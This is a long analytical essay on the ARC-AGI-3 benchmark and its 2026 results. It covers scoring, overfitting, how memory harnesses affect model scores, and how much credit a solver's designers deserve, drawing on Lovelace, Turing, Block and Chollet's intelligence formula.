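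*ARC-AGI-3* explains that ten members of the public tried each game before its release. The human baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions among those who finished it. If the baseline is *h* actions and an AI takes *a* actions, the AI scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level. With a baseline of 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%.

The Foundation squares the ratio so that trial and error lowers the score more. Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the last counts five times as much as the first, so an AI that finishes only the first three at the human pace scores 6/15, or 40%, for the game. If it took twice as many actions, it would score 10%. Beating the human pace earns a small bonus that can offset a slow level but not an unfinished one. The final score is the average over all the games.

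A perfect score is well above what a typical person achieves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored about 48%.

Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason, take notes or run programs between moves without lowering its score. This gives developers a strong incentive to build software that helps the model think before it acts.

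### Hidden games and two kinds of overfitting

The 110 hidden games use a wider range of mechanics than the 25 public ones. The designers considered two games too similar if they found a single program that solved both and was less than half the combined length of two separate solutions.

The ARC Prize Foundation has given conflicting accounts of which games are harder. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the hidden games as significantly harder than the public ones. In its current testing policy, the Foundation says the public games are harder than the semi-private ones, and that it accepts a new result if the two scores are within 15 points of each other. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, which fits the earlier description better.

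The official leaderboard excludes scores on the public games because the Foundation cannot stop developers from studying those games. To show how little such scores can mean, the Foundation published a program that scores 100% on every public game by replaying recorded human moves. The program is the simplest form of Chollet's lookup table, since it stores the right moves and would be useless in any other game.

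The Foundation calls this task-specific overfitting, which covers any system whose developers knew the public games and then tested it on them. Domain-specific overfitting is broader. It covers systems built to play ARC-AGI-3 games in general, either by training on large numbers of imitation games or by using a harness that contains strategies for them. Hidden games protect only against task-specific overfitting. (By these definitions, the hand-written operations of the 2020 winner were domain-specific.)

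The definition is strict enough that even choosing which tools to give a model can count, because the choice may reflect what a developer has learned about the games. The Foundation says it does not want to measure "the amount of human intelligence" that went into a system designed for the benchmark.

### Harnesses built on three games

Before the launch, the Foundation worked with outside researchers who built harnesses for three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33. A team at Duke University concentrated on memory. Each screen contains 4,096 cells, so a record of the whole game soon exceeds what a model can read at once. The Duke harness lets the model write Python code to search its past screens and moves. It could, for example, list the cells that changed whenever it pressed a certain key. A model using the harness solved all three games with about as many actions as people needed.

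The Foundation then tried the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. On a variant of the game TR87, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with Duke's. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% with and without the harness.

Duke's software did not change the model itself, so the TR87 result shows that the model could read the screens and use the controls well enough to win. The Foundation also concluded that what such harnesses achieve on games their designers have seen "does not translate to unseen environments", but its example doesn't support this. Neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three games the researchers had worked with, so the harness succeeded on one unfamiliar game, scoring 97.1% on TR87, and failed on another, BP35. The paper gives figures for only these two games, so it doesn't show how often the harness transfers to new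 ones.

The software company Symbolica also solved the three games with its Arcgentica harness. One model directs the work without playing, while others play and send it short summaries, which keeps the director's record of the game small. In *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, lairv, a user of the forum Hacker News, passed on the developers' claim that the harness was not specific to ARC. Chollet replied that it was "100% ARC-AGI-3 specific" and told readers to look at its prompts.

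Both sides may have been partly right. Delegating work and summarising the results helps with many long tasks, but instructions written for these games are useful only there. Finding out which raised the score would require running Arcgentica without the ARC-specific instructions.

### A rule against harnesses

The ARC Prize Foundation had already tried to discourage overfitted agents in a preview contest in the summer of 2025, with three public games and three hidden ones. It reserved the right to refuse any entry it believed was overfitted to the public games. The winner, StochasticGoose by Tufa Labs, scored 12.58% using a small network trained to predict which actions would change the screen. The Foundation describes the top two entries as informed searches that relied on chance to find a winning combination.

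For the full launch in March 2026, the Foundation adopted a stricter rule for the official leaderboard, allowing no harness and no tools. It told each model in a short prompt that it was playing a game, that its goal was to win, and that its whole reply would be carried to the next turn. The Foundation compared this to a person visiting its testing centre for the first time and playing without advice or equipment. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%.

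Developers could report results with harnesses on a separate community leaderboard, which the Foundation doesn't normally verify. According to *OpenClaw leads official ARC-AGI-3 community leaderboard*, the Foundation's own adaptation of the OpenClaw harness scored 5.2% there in May. The harness had memory and could run code, so these features were evidently not enough to do well with the model the Foundation used.

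Even a "no harness" setup needs a program to send each screen to the model, and somebody has to decide what the model can still see from earlier turns. These decisions caused the dispute that followed.

### Two settings for memory

In July 2026, OpenAI reported that ARC Prize's software discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move. On the next turn, the model could see its past actions and some brief notes, but not the plan behind those actions. The software also dropped the oldest part of the record when it exceeded 175,000 characters, which is enough for at most 42 screens of 4,096 cells each. People take about 50 actions to complete one level of vc33, so a model that took as many would lose the record of the level's beginning before it reached the end.

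GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI switched on two settings. "Retained reasoning" keeps the model's private reasoning from one turn to the next, and "compaction" replaces a long history with a summary instead of cutting off its beginning. With both on, the model also wrote about a sixth as much text.

In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* compared the models' recorded reasoning with a written strategy for each game to find the causes of their low scores. OpenAI says this analysis inspired its own. OpenAI saw GPT-5.6 Sol dwell on each action and make little progress, but attributed much of the confusion to the harness. The improvement supports this diagnosis, but OpenAI reports the two settings together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

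The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with the 30.2% that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had just scored on the official leaderboard. However, the two models played different games, because OpenAI used the public set and the official leaderboard uses the semi-private one. The fair comparison is between GPT-5.6 Sol's two scores on the public set.

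Chollet accepted much of OpenAI's argument. According to The Decoder, he distinguished harnesses that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format from general settings that are available to every customer and were not developed for ARC-AGI-3. He considered these general settings fair. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" if companies use different settings, but found it acceptable as long as ARC Prize reports the settings and costs clearly.

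### GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it in two ways. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The provider adapter uses the model company's memory features, which compact long histories and preserve the model's private reasoning in a form ARC Prize cannot read. The scores below are for the semi-private games, with the cost of each run in brackets.

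| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* states that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". The usual comparison of that score with 62.7% changes both the harness and the effort level, since the 99.9% comes from high effort and the 62.7% from maximum effort. The harness makes a difference of 36 points at maximum effort and 60 points at medium effort.

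More reasoning added 24 points with the standard harness and almost nothing with the adapter. One likely explanation is that a model that loses its earlier thoughts, as it does with the standard harness, must work out the game again on every turn, and thinking longer partly makes up for this. With the adapter, the model can build on what it has already worked out.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". This is strong evidence that the adapter matters more than the amount of reasoning. It also complicates OpenAI's explanation of the gap. If that setting switches private reasoning off, the adapter has little reasoning to preserve, and most of the benefit must come from something else, such as a fuller record of the game.

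Constantin also objects to a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because Astra was scored with the adapter and Sol with the standard harness. Astra's best score on the standard harness was 62.7%, still eight times Sol's, so the newer model was much better even without the adapter.

Astra was not an exception. Faisal gives the scores of three later models:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
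|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% | Not reported |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

With the adapter, the OpenAI and Google models are almost tied near the maximum score. On the standard harness they are 20 points apart, and Anthropic's model leads both. The standard harness is therefore more useful for ranking models, even if it underestimates what each can do with its usual software.

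ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now includes scores from both harnesses. According to the testing policy, the two "answer different evaluation questions" and ARC Prize labels them separately. Models still get no tools, such as code execution, unless ARC Prize declares them. In less than six months, the rule had changed from allowing no harness to allowing general memory features, while strategies written for the games remained banned.

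This is less of a reversal than it seems, because the Foundation had predicted in *ARC-AGI-3* that the best general ideas from harnesses would eventually become part of the models' own services. Its example was chain-of-thought prompting, which outside researchers first added to a model and OpenAI later built into o1. Compaction has followed a similar path, and once a company offers it to every customer, banning it means testing a product that few customers use.

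### Astra's shorthand

According to ARC Prize, Astra expressed each unfamiliar game as a set of logical rules and invented a compact notation to track the board and plan its moves. ARC Prize calls this notation a domain-specific language.

The developers of earlier ARC solvers chose the commands of such languages before the test, whereas Astra devised its notation while playing games it had not seen before. The model therefore decided what to represent, which is a large part of solving an unfamiliar problem. Short notes also help on the standard harness, where the model loses whatever it doesn't write down.

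Astra's training presumably included plenty of programming languages and logical notation, and OpenAI may have trained it on similar games, so the notation does not prove that the model relied only on general ability. But the notation is unlikely to have come from either harness, because neither supplies any rules or symbols for the games.

### Perfect scores on the public games

In the summer of 2026, several teams reported near-perfect scores using their own harnesses. These scores are self-reported and cover only the public games.

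NVIDIA reported the highest score, 100% with Claude Opus 5. Its harness, AVO, completed all 183 levels of the 25 public games in 6,624 actions. NVIDIA originally developed AVO to speed up the low-level programs that run on its processors. In one such project, AVO worked for seven days, explored more than 500 ideas and produced 40 versions of a program. AVO stores what it has learned in a lasting memory, and a supervisor component steps in when the main agent gets stuck.

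NVIDIA argues that AVO's success in both fields shows that its machinery is general. The underlying agent stayed the same and received no description of the games' rules or goals. But NVIDIA connected it to the games through a new interface, partly modelled on VISTA, a harness that had already completed the same 183 levels with the same model. The interface may therefore have given AVO some of what other developers had learned about presenting these games.

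The announcement says that AVO raised Claude Opus 5 "from a 30% model baseline to 100%". The 30% is the official result on the semi-private games, reported in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). NVIDIA warns that the difference between the two figures doesn't measure AVO's contribution, because the reasoning setting and evaluation also differed. The comparison with VISTA is closer, since both systems played the public games with Opus 5. VISTA needed 7,542 actions, about 14% more than AVO, but the two systems differ in too many ways to show which feature let AVO use fewer.

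Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports a similar result using Opus 5 with a general kit for building agents. It also compares its score with Opus 5's 30.16%, and says the difference shows how much intelligence "gets left on the table without a harness". Outside developers cannot play the hidden games on their own, so this comparison presumably has the same flaw.

A third harness, Schema, gives the model more direction. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues have the model play "like physicists". The model first decides which parts of the screen are objects, then writes the game's rules as a program, checks the program against what has happened and uses it to plan. Schema scored 98.98% with two Claude models and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol.

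Zeng and colleagues also used a stronger model or setting to rerun every game on which the first attempt had scored below 80%. They kept the better result for each game, so the reruns could raise the total score but not lower it. The human testers had one attempt at each game, so Schema's score isn't directly comparable with theirs.

These harnesses differ considerably, so a single trick is less likely to explain their success. Strong models with a good memory and the ability to run code may be able to master the public games. But every developer could study those games beforehand, and a replay program also scores 100% on them. Scores on the hidden games would show how much the developers' familiarity with the public games had helped.

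### Memory or knowledge of the games?

Harnesses often combine a good memory, which lets a model use what it has discovered for itself, with instructions about ARC's games, which let it use what a developer discovered. The two affect the interpretation of a score differently, because any gain from the instructions partly reflects the developer's knowledge of the games.

The gap between ARC Prize's two harnesses looks like an effect of memory. OpenAI uses the same features in ChatGPT and Codex, and they contain nothing about the games. Astra's scores come from 55 hidden games, so neither recorded moves nor tuning to the public games could have produced them. OpenAI chose its two settings after seeing a model do poorly on the benchmark, which might count as targeting under the Foundation's strict definition. However, two on/off settings allow only four combinations, all of them general, so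 choosing among them can't add much knowledge about ARC.

The comparison with human players also supports using the adapter. The people in the testing centre had no tools, but they remembered what they had just been thinking. A model that loses its reasoning after every move faces a harder task than they did.

The standard harness is still defensible because it tests whether a model can decide what is worth writing down, and Claude Fable 5.2's 81.2% shows that a model can do this well. A person with a poor memory can learn to keep good notes, and a very capable model should be able to as well. The points a model loses on this harness don't measure designers' knowledge of ARC, but they may reflect unfamiliar working conditions as well as poor note-taking, since OpenAI says it trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view.

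The best score with minimal software rose from 0.5% in March to 81.2% by December. Harness engineering can't explain most of this increase, although ARC Prize's software may have changed somewhat during the year. Better general ability could explain it, and so could training on ARC-like games, which would be domain-specific overfitting inside the model that a rule about harnesses doesn't prevent.

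The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raises the possibility that Claude Opus 5's gain on ARC-AGI-3 does not reflect an equally large improvement at unfamiliar games in general. The model scored about four times the previous record. Anthropic developed it after the games' format had become public and has not explained the gain. On Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 scored 43.4, statistically tied with Anthropic's earlier Fable 5. A general improvement of that size should have put Opus 5 clearly ahead on Witness too.

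This is suggestive but far from conclusive, because the two benchmarks use different games and scoring methods. ARC-AGI-3 squares the efficiency ratio, which magnifies differences. If a model cuts its actions on a level from three times the human number to one and a half times, its score rises from 11% to 44%, while a test that only counted finished levels would record no change.

The evidence doesn't separate memory from knowledge for the harnesses tested only on public games. Schema's instructions to form a theory and test it would be good advice in most unfamiliar situations, but Zeng and colleagues chose them for a benchmark whose format they knew. The case for generality is strongest for AVO, because NVIDIA had already used it for other work. The replay program is the only clear case in which people supplied everything.

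### The 2026 games contest

The Kaggle contest is a better test of purpose-built harnesses because it scores them on private games. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56% and that Yi-Chia Chen's Fields Model came second. Nobody claimed the $700,000 grand prize.

Tufa Labs had also won a prize for the best entry by the end of June. ARC Prize describes that version, The Duck, as a small open language model that treats each game as a programming problem. The harness turns the state of the game into Python variables, and the model writes and runs code to examine them, much as in the Duke harness. The final program may differ considerably from The Duck. In the same contest, Frieder's agents scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard without any training on the test games. They recorded confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files.

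Contest entrants may design their programs specifically for ARC-AGI-3, so the winning score could depend heavily on domain-specific knowledge. It can't come mainly from task-specific overfitting, because the developers had not seen the private games. The score also weakens the Foundation's early claim that engineered harnesses don't transfer to unseen games. By December, Tufa Labs' offline program, built for the benchmark, had scored 72.56% on the private games, slightly more than GPT-6.2 Astra scored on the semi-private games with the standard harness. The two hidden sets may differ in difficulty, so these scores don't show that Tufa Labs' program plays better.

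Alexis Fox, who helped develop the Duke harness, and several co-authors won first place in the contest's separate research paper competition. Their method gives a model a complete record of what it has seen and done and lets it search that record with code.

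## Whose intelligence a score shows

The program that replays recorded human moves scores 100% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games without any intelligence of its own. For most other solvers, it is harder to tell how much of the success comes from the people who built them. The same question arose about the earliest designs for computers, and Chollet's 2019 paper contains a formula meant to discount what a system gets from its makers.

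### Lovelace's objection

In the 1840s Ada Lovelace wrote a memoir about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage. She wrote that the machine "has no pretensions to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. Turing (1950) considered this as an objection to the idea that machines might think. He agreed with Douglas Hartree, another computing pioneer, that Lovelace had seen no evidence of a machine that could think for itself, but that this didn't rule out building one.

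One variant of the objection is that a machine can never do anything really new. Turing asked how people could be sure that their own original work was not "the growth of the seed planted" by their teachers. Another variant is that a machine can never surprise us. Turing replied that machines surprised him all the time, and that this seems odd only if we assume that we instantly see every consequence of what we know. His reply fits the program that won the 2020 contest, because Wind wrote all its operations himself but could not have known which of 407 million sequences would solve a given hidden puzzle.

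Surprise is weak evidence of intelligence. Turing wrote a small program that answered one sixteen-digit number with another, and he defied anyone to predict its replies, but being unpredictable did not make the program intelligent. He expected his critics to say that his surprises come from his own creativity and "reflect no credit on the machine". He answered only that being surprised by a person or a book takes just as much creativity.

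### Block's stored conversations

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that takes the Turing test but clearly deserves no credit for its replies. In the test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and has to tell which is which. The machine's programmers list every conversation that fits into an hour and in which one side's replies are sensible. They might write the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. The machine finds a listed conversation that begins with the exchange so far and types the next line.

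Block's machine, which takes its replies from a stored list of conversations, would pass the Turing test, yet he says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Nobody could build it, since by his estimate the list would need about 10<sup>1500</sup> conversations. But his argument only requires the machine to be logically possible, because he is attacking the view that the ability to reply sensibly is enough for intelligence.

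*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes. An investigator who accepts Block's view has to look inside a solver to judge whether it is intelligent, while for one who accepts the reply's view, the solver's behaviour should be enough. Both methods give the same answer for the replay program, because its code contains only stored moves and it would fail any new game.

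Block argues that his machine lacks intelligence because its programmers thought of every reply beforehand. This doesn't rule out intelligence in every machine that people design. Block says an intelligent machine would presumably have mechanisms for learning and solving problems, so its intelligence would be its own, just as ours is our own even though our parents produced us.

We can also ask whether anyone worked out an ARC solver's answer, or the rule behind it, in advance. Hodel did so for all 400 of the training tasks he wrote programs for. Wind had worked out the steps his program combined, but not the rule of any hidden task.

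Block allows for such intermediate cases. He writes that a performance misleads us "to the degree that" it echoes the intelligence of another system. He describes a man, Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. Jones's brilliant play is no evidence of his intelligence, because it merely echoes theirs.

### Chollet's formula

Chollet answers the charge of moving the goalposts by saying that it confuses the process of intelligence with its product, and his formal definitions make the same distinction. An "intelligent system" produces a "skill program", which performs the task. In Wind's solver, the search is the intelligent system, and a sequence it finds, such as erasing a colour, cropping the grid and rotating it by 180 degrees, is the skill program. In Hodel's collection of 400 skill programs, the intelligent system is Hodel, who produced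 them.

A score measures the skill program. To assess the system that produced it, Chollet proposes this formula, in which p<sub>C</sub> replaces his symbol for probability to avoid confusion with priors:

I = average over tasks T of [ ω<sub>T</sub> · θ<sub>T</sub> · Σ<sub>C</sub> p<sub>C</sub> · GD / (P + E) ]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| T | A task, such as one ARC puzzle, from a chosen range of tasks |
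| θ<sub>T</sub> | The level of skill that counts as solving the task |
| ω<sub>T</sub> | The value that the person setting the test places on reaching that level |
| C | A curriculum, meaning the situations, responses and feedback the system learns from |
| p<sub>C</sub> | The probability of that curriculum |
| GD | Generalization difficulty |
| P | Priors |
| E | Experience |

The sum covers only the curricula that bring the system up to the required skill, so a system that sometimes fails to learn the task gets a lower value.

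The last three terms depend on algorithmic complexity. The complexity of a string, H(s), is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. H(s | t) is the length of the shortest program that outputs s when it receives t as input. If S is the shortest program that solves the task well enough, then:

P = [H(S) − H(S | initial system)] / H(S)

GD = H(S | training solution, initial system) / H(S)

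Priors are the part of the solution that the system already contains before it sees any examples. Only relevant knowledge counts, so unrelated knowledge, such as French history, hardly counts against the system.

Generalization difficulty is the part of a task's solution left unexplained by the initial system and the shortest program that handles the training examples perfectly, taken together. Chollet describes it in words as the part these two explain, but his formula measures the part they don't. In his example of labelled points on a line, a learner sees that −0.75 is false and 0.15 is true. One of the shortest rules that fit is "true if greater than zero", but it fails on the next point, −0.1, which is true. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right.

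Experience is the sum of the relevant new information available to the system at each training step, divided by H(S). If a fast learner needs the first ten steps and a slow one needs 100, only ten steps count against the fast learner.

### Two solvers with the same score

If two solvers reach the same skill on the same task and always succeed, their results under the formula differ only in GD / (P + E). If both have a generalization difficulty (GD) of 0.6 and experience (E) of 0.1, but the first has priors (P) of 0.1 and the second has priors of 0.7, the first gets 0.6 / 0.2 = 3.0 and the second gets 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. Under the formula, the first solver is four times as intelligent, even though both have the same score.

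The second set of numbers is impossible under Chollet's definitions. If a solver starts with 70% of the solution, no more than 30% can be missing, so its generalization difficulty is at most 0.3. Its value is then at most 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375, an eighth of the first solver's. Prior knowledge lowers the value by both reducing the numerator and increasing the denominator. This fits Chollet's remark that a system able to do a task from the start would have very low generalization difficulty and score poorly.

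The same reasoning gives a rough figure for Wind's program. Picking one sequence out of 407 million takes about 29 binary digits. Suppose the shortest program that solves some puzzle is 1,000 digits long, and a sequence of four library operations is equivalent to it. Anyone who has the library then needs only about 29 more digits, so the program's priors are at least 97% and its generalization difficulty is at most 3%. Its value is about 0.03.

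That number means little by itself. People also know about rotation and counting before they see a puzzle, so their priors would be high too. The formula is useful mainly for comparing systems.

### Why nobody can calculate the terms

The figure of 1,000 digits was a guess, and there is no general method for finding the true one. Identifying the shortest program requires knowing which shorter candidates eventually stop with the right output, and no algorithm can determine that in every case. Any program that works gives an upper limit on the complexity, but nobody can tell in general how far that limit is above the true value. Gurevich (2024) adds in *On a measure of intelligence* that no computable function stays within a fixed distance of the true value.

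Complexity also depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes it by at most a constant, which Chollet treats as harmless, but the constant can be enormous, and it changes ratios. In Gurevich's example, generalization difficulty is 1/100, or 0.01. In a language where every complexity is a million higher, the same task gives 1,000,001 / 1,000,100, or almost 1. Choosing one language with very little built-in information would prevent such swings, but the quantities would still be uncomputable.

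Chollet did not expect anyone to calculate them exactly. He considered it generally impractical to measure prior knowledge in full and recommended comparing only systems with similar priors. He also planned to estimate the difficulty of ARC tasks from how well people did on them. Gurevich thinks that the approach doesn't really depend on the mathematics, which can still serve as motivation. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant, whom Gurevich consulted, raised a more basic doubt, asking what real-world phenomenon the definition corresponds to, since the everyday notion of intelligence is so broad. Chollet had already conceded that other definitions may be equally valid and claimed only that his was useful.

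The formula also leaves out where a system's knowledge came from, which matters for assigning credit. A model trained on ARC puzzles that happened to be in its web data gets the same value as an identical model whose makers chose those puzzles on purpose. A low value shows that the solver had little left to work out, but it doesn't show that its designers worked out the rest.

### Evolution and education

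People also start with knowledge, which they got from evolution. If knowledge supplied by designers counts against a solver, this inherited knowledge should count against a person. Chollet accepts that people have such priors and considers them the source of our ability to learn. His solution is to have people and machines start with the same priors.

He adds that evolution passes on information very slowly and can record only features of the world that stay the same for a very long time. It could give people a sense of objects and space but could not prepare them for particular ARC puzzles, whereas Wind had solved 200 of the puzzles.

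However, ARC favours people because its tasks use flat grids. Chollet notes that people do very well at two-dimensional navigation and packing puzzles, much less well in three dimensions, and cannot cope with four. They are good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a plane, but worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest. A person's ARC score therefore partly reflects abilities that evolved. Chollet can accept this because he set out to measure humanlike intelligence, not intelligence in general.

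Turing compared evolution with the work of an experimenter who builds a learning machine. The machine's structure corresponds to heredity, changes to it correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement corresponds to natural selection. Turing expected the experimenter to be faster, because someone who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a change that will fix it. ARC developers work in much the same way. A developer who diagnoses a failure and writes the remedy has solved part of the problem, and so has a claim to credit that evolution lacks, since natural selection involves no understanding of the problems it prepares an animal for.

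Education is a harder objection, because teachers understand what they teach, yet we still credit pupils with what they go on to do. One relevant difference is how much the teacher passes on. Turing observed that if a teacher can only reward and punish, the amount of information the pupil receives cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. Marking an ARC answer right or wrong conveys at most one bit, whereas a written solution reveals the whole rule. Reinforcement learning therefore leaves more for the model to work out than training on human-written solutions does, although whoever chooses the practice puzzles also teaches it something.

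It also matters whether the teaching is aimed at the test. Chollet points out that intelligence tests rely on the assumption that people haven't practised for them. This assumption rules out coaching but not ordinary schooling. Training a language model on mathematics and code is more like schooling, while training it on hundreds of thousands of imitation ARC puzzles is coaching.

### Counting solver and designer as one system

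Contestants could reply that a score belongs to them and their program together, as Chollet's developer-aware standard allows. But if the 2020 winner was Wind and his program together, their experience includes every puzzle Wind studied and every score he received, so the pair learned much less efficiently than the program's record alone suggests.

Users usually get the program without its developer. Chollet wanted systems that could handle new tasks without further human intervention, but Wind's program could not extend its own library when a puzzle needed an operation it lacked. A score that reflects both the developer and the program is a fair way to reward a team, but it overestimates what the program can do alone.

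Block's comparison of his machine with a two-way radio helps define when the designer is really present. A radio gives sensible replies because a person at the other end hears the question. The programmers of Block's machine never hear it, so they can contribute only what they stored beforehand. The same is true of ARC contestants once their programs start running offline, apart from what they have learned from earlier scores.

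### The disputed line around core knowledge

The distinction between core knowledge and ARC-specific priors is harder to apply because there is no settled list of what people know innately. The 2019 list included numbers and counting. The list in *ARC-AGI-3* has objects, geometry, basic physics and agents, but not counting. Gurevich cites a summary by Elizabeth Spelke and Katherine Kinzler that adds a possible fifth system, for thinking about social partners. Chollet expected such changes and said the test should evolve as psychologists learn more.

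He also set a much stricter rule than his own foundation follows. He wrote that systems with more extensive priors than the test assumes "should not be benchmarked using such a test". Taken literally, this would exclude every language model, since they all have priors far beyond core knowledge.

*ARC-AGI-3* instead bases its criterion on whether anyone specially prepared the system for the benchmark. This avoids most of the argument about what is innate. Outsiders can sometimes check for such preparation in a solver's code, but this is harder with commercial models. The criterion is also more lenient about accidental exposure than the formula would be.

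The boundary between core knowledge and ARC-specific knowledge is unclear, but some cases fall plainly on one side. Whatever psychologists decide about counting, rotation is close to core knowledge, and a program that generates puzzles where a symmetrical pattern is missing a piece is specific to ARC.

### Human work inside a general model

The formula only partly supports the argument that everything language models do echoes human intelligence because they learn from what people have written. By that argument, much of the credit for GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 games with the standard harness would belong to millions of authors. What the model learned from them about grids, planning and programming counts as priors, but most of their writing is irrelevant to the games.

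Asking whether anyone had already thought of the answer gives a clearer result. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics. Like every mathematician, the model relied on human mathematics, but it could not have copied a proof from its training data if nobody had found one.

The proof is better evidence of a model's own problem-solving than solving a hidden ARC puzzle, which may closely resemble one the model has practised on. But mathematics, like ARC, has plenty of material to learn from and answers that a computer can check, so the proof doesn't show that the model would do equally well in every field.

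### The seven cases compared

| Case | What people supplied | Fixed before the hidden tasks were seen? | Does it help outside ARC? | Results on unlike tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written operations | Wind's 142 variants and a search | Yes | The search method could, the grid operations hardly | 17.0% on ARC-AGI-1, 1.6% on ARC-AGI-2 |
| Reused hidden tasks | Choices guided by about 10,000 scores | No, scores influenced later versions | No | Not tested separately; the 2024 winner did not drop on a fresh set of similar tasks |
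| Artificial puzzles | Generators, training puzzles and augmentations | Yes, though the model then trains on each hidden puzzle's examples | Test-time training could, the puzzles probably little | The 2024 winner fell from 56.0% to 2.5% on ARC-AGI-2 |
| Small networks | A training loop, puzzle labels and augmentations | The design was, but the weights were not | Yes, with retraining, on Sudoku and mazes | HRM scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2 |
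| Frontier models | Text, feedback and some ARC material | Apparently, but companies disclose little | Yes, in mathematics and programming | o3 fell from 53% to 3% on ARC-AGI-2; GPT-6 Astra later scored 62.7% on the games |
| Programs around language models | Prompts, checks, schedules and extra training | Mostly, apart from changes made after seeing scores | Much of it probably does | On the public leaderboards, which don't decide the prizes, Frieder's agents scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on the games |
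| Harnesses for the games | Memory, tools and sometimes advice on how to play | Yes for hidden games; developers could study the public ones | Memory and tools do, advice about the games does not | Duke's raised one new game from 0% to 97.1% and left another at 0% |

Results on dissimilar tasks are the hardest to interpret, because scores fell sharply on ARC-AGI-2 for every kind of solver in early 2025. Frieder's two scores come from separate contest entries, so they show that the approach carries over to the games, but not that a single program does so unchanged.

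Hodel's 400 programs and the replay program show human intelligence most clearly, because people worked out everything in advance. The best evidence of a model's own ability comes from software that adds no information about the task. In the ARC-AGI-3 game cd82, no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with two general memory settings. The settings contain none of the game's rules, so the model must have worked them out, unless its training had included this public game.

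Points gained by tuning to a reused test set depend on which 100 tasks happened to be in it, so they reflect neither the solver's intelligence nor the designer's.

For most other entries, the program deserves some of the credit, but how much varies. Wind's program found the right sequences of steps, but Wind had made each step so powerful that four were enough. Solvers trained on artificial puzzles have to adapt to each new task, but their designers taught them what to expect. Larger models helped produce NVARC's puzzles and did some of the reasoning in the process, so the winning program partly reflected their work.

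Small networks such as TRM received far less help with ARC's rules than heavily prepared solvers did, so they may deserve more credit for scoring 40% than those solvers do for scoring higher. However, training on the test puzzles' own examples also counts as experience.

Researchers can measure a component's contribution by removing it, but contributions measured this way don't always add up to the full score. On ARC-AGI-2, Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% alone and 54% with Poetiq's refinement loop. Adding the loop gained 23 points, but the loop would score nothing without a model to write its programs. The model's contribution is therefore 31 points if one counts the model first and 54 if one counts the loop first, and no further test of the two can show which figure is right.
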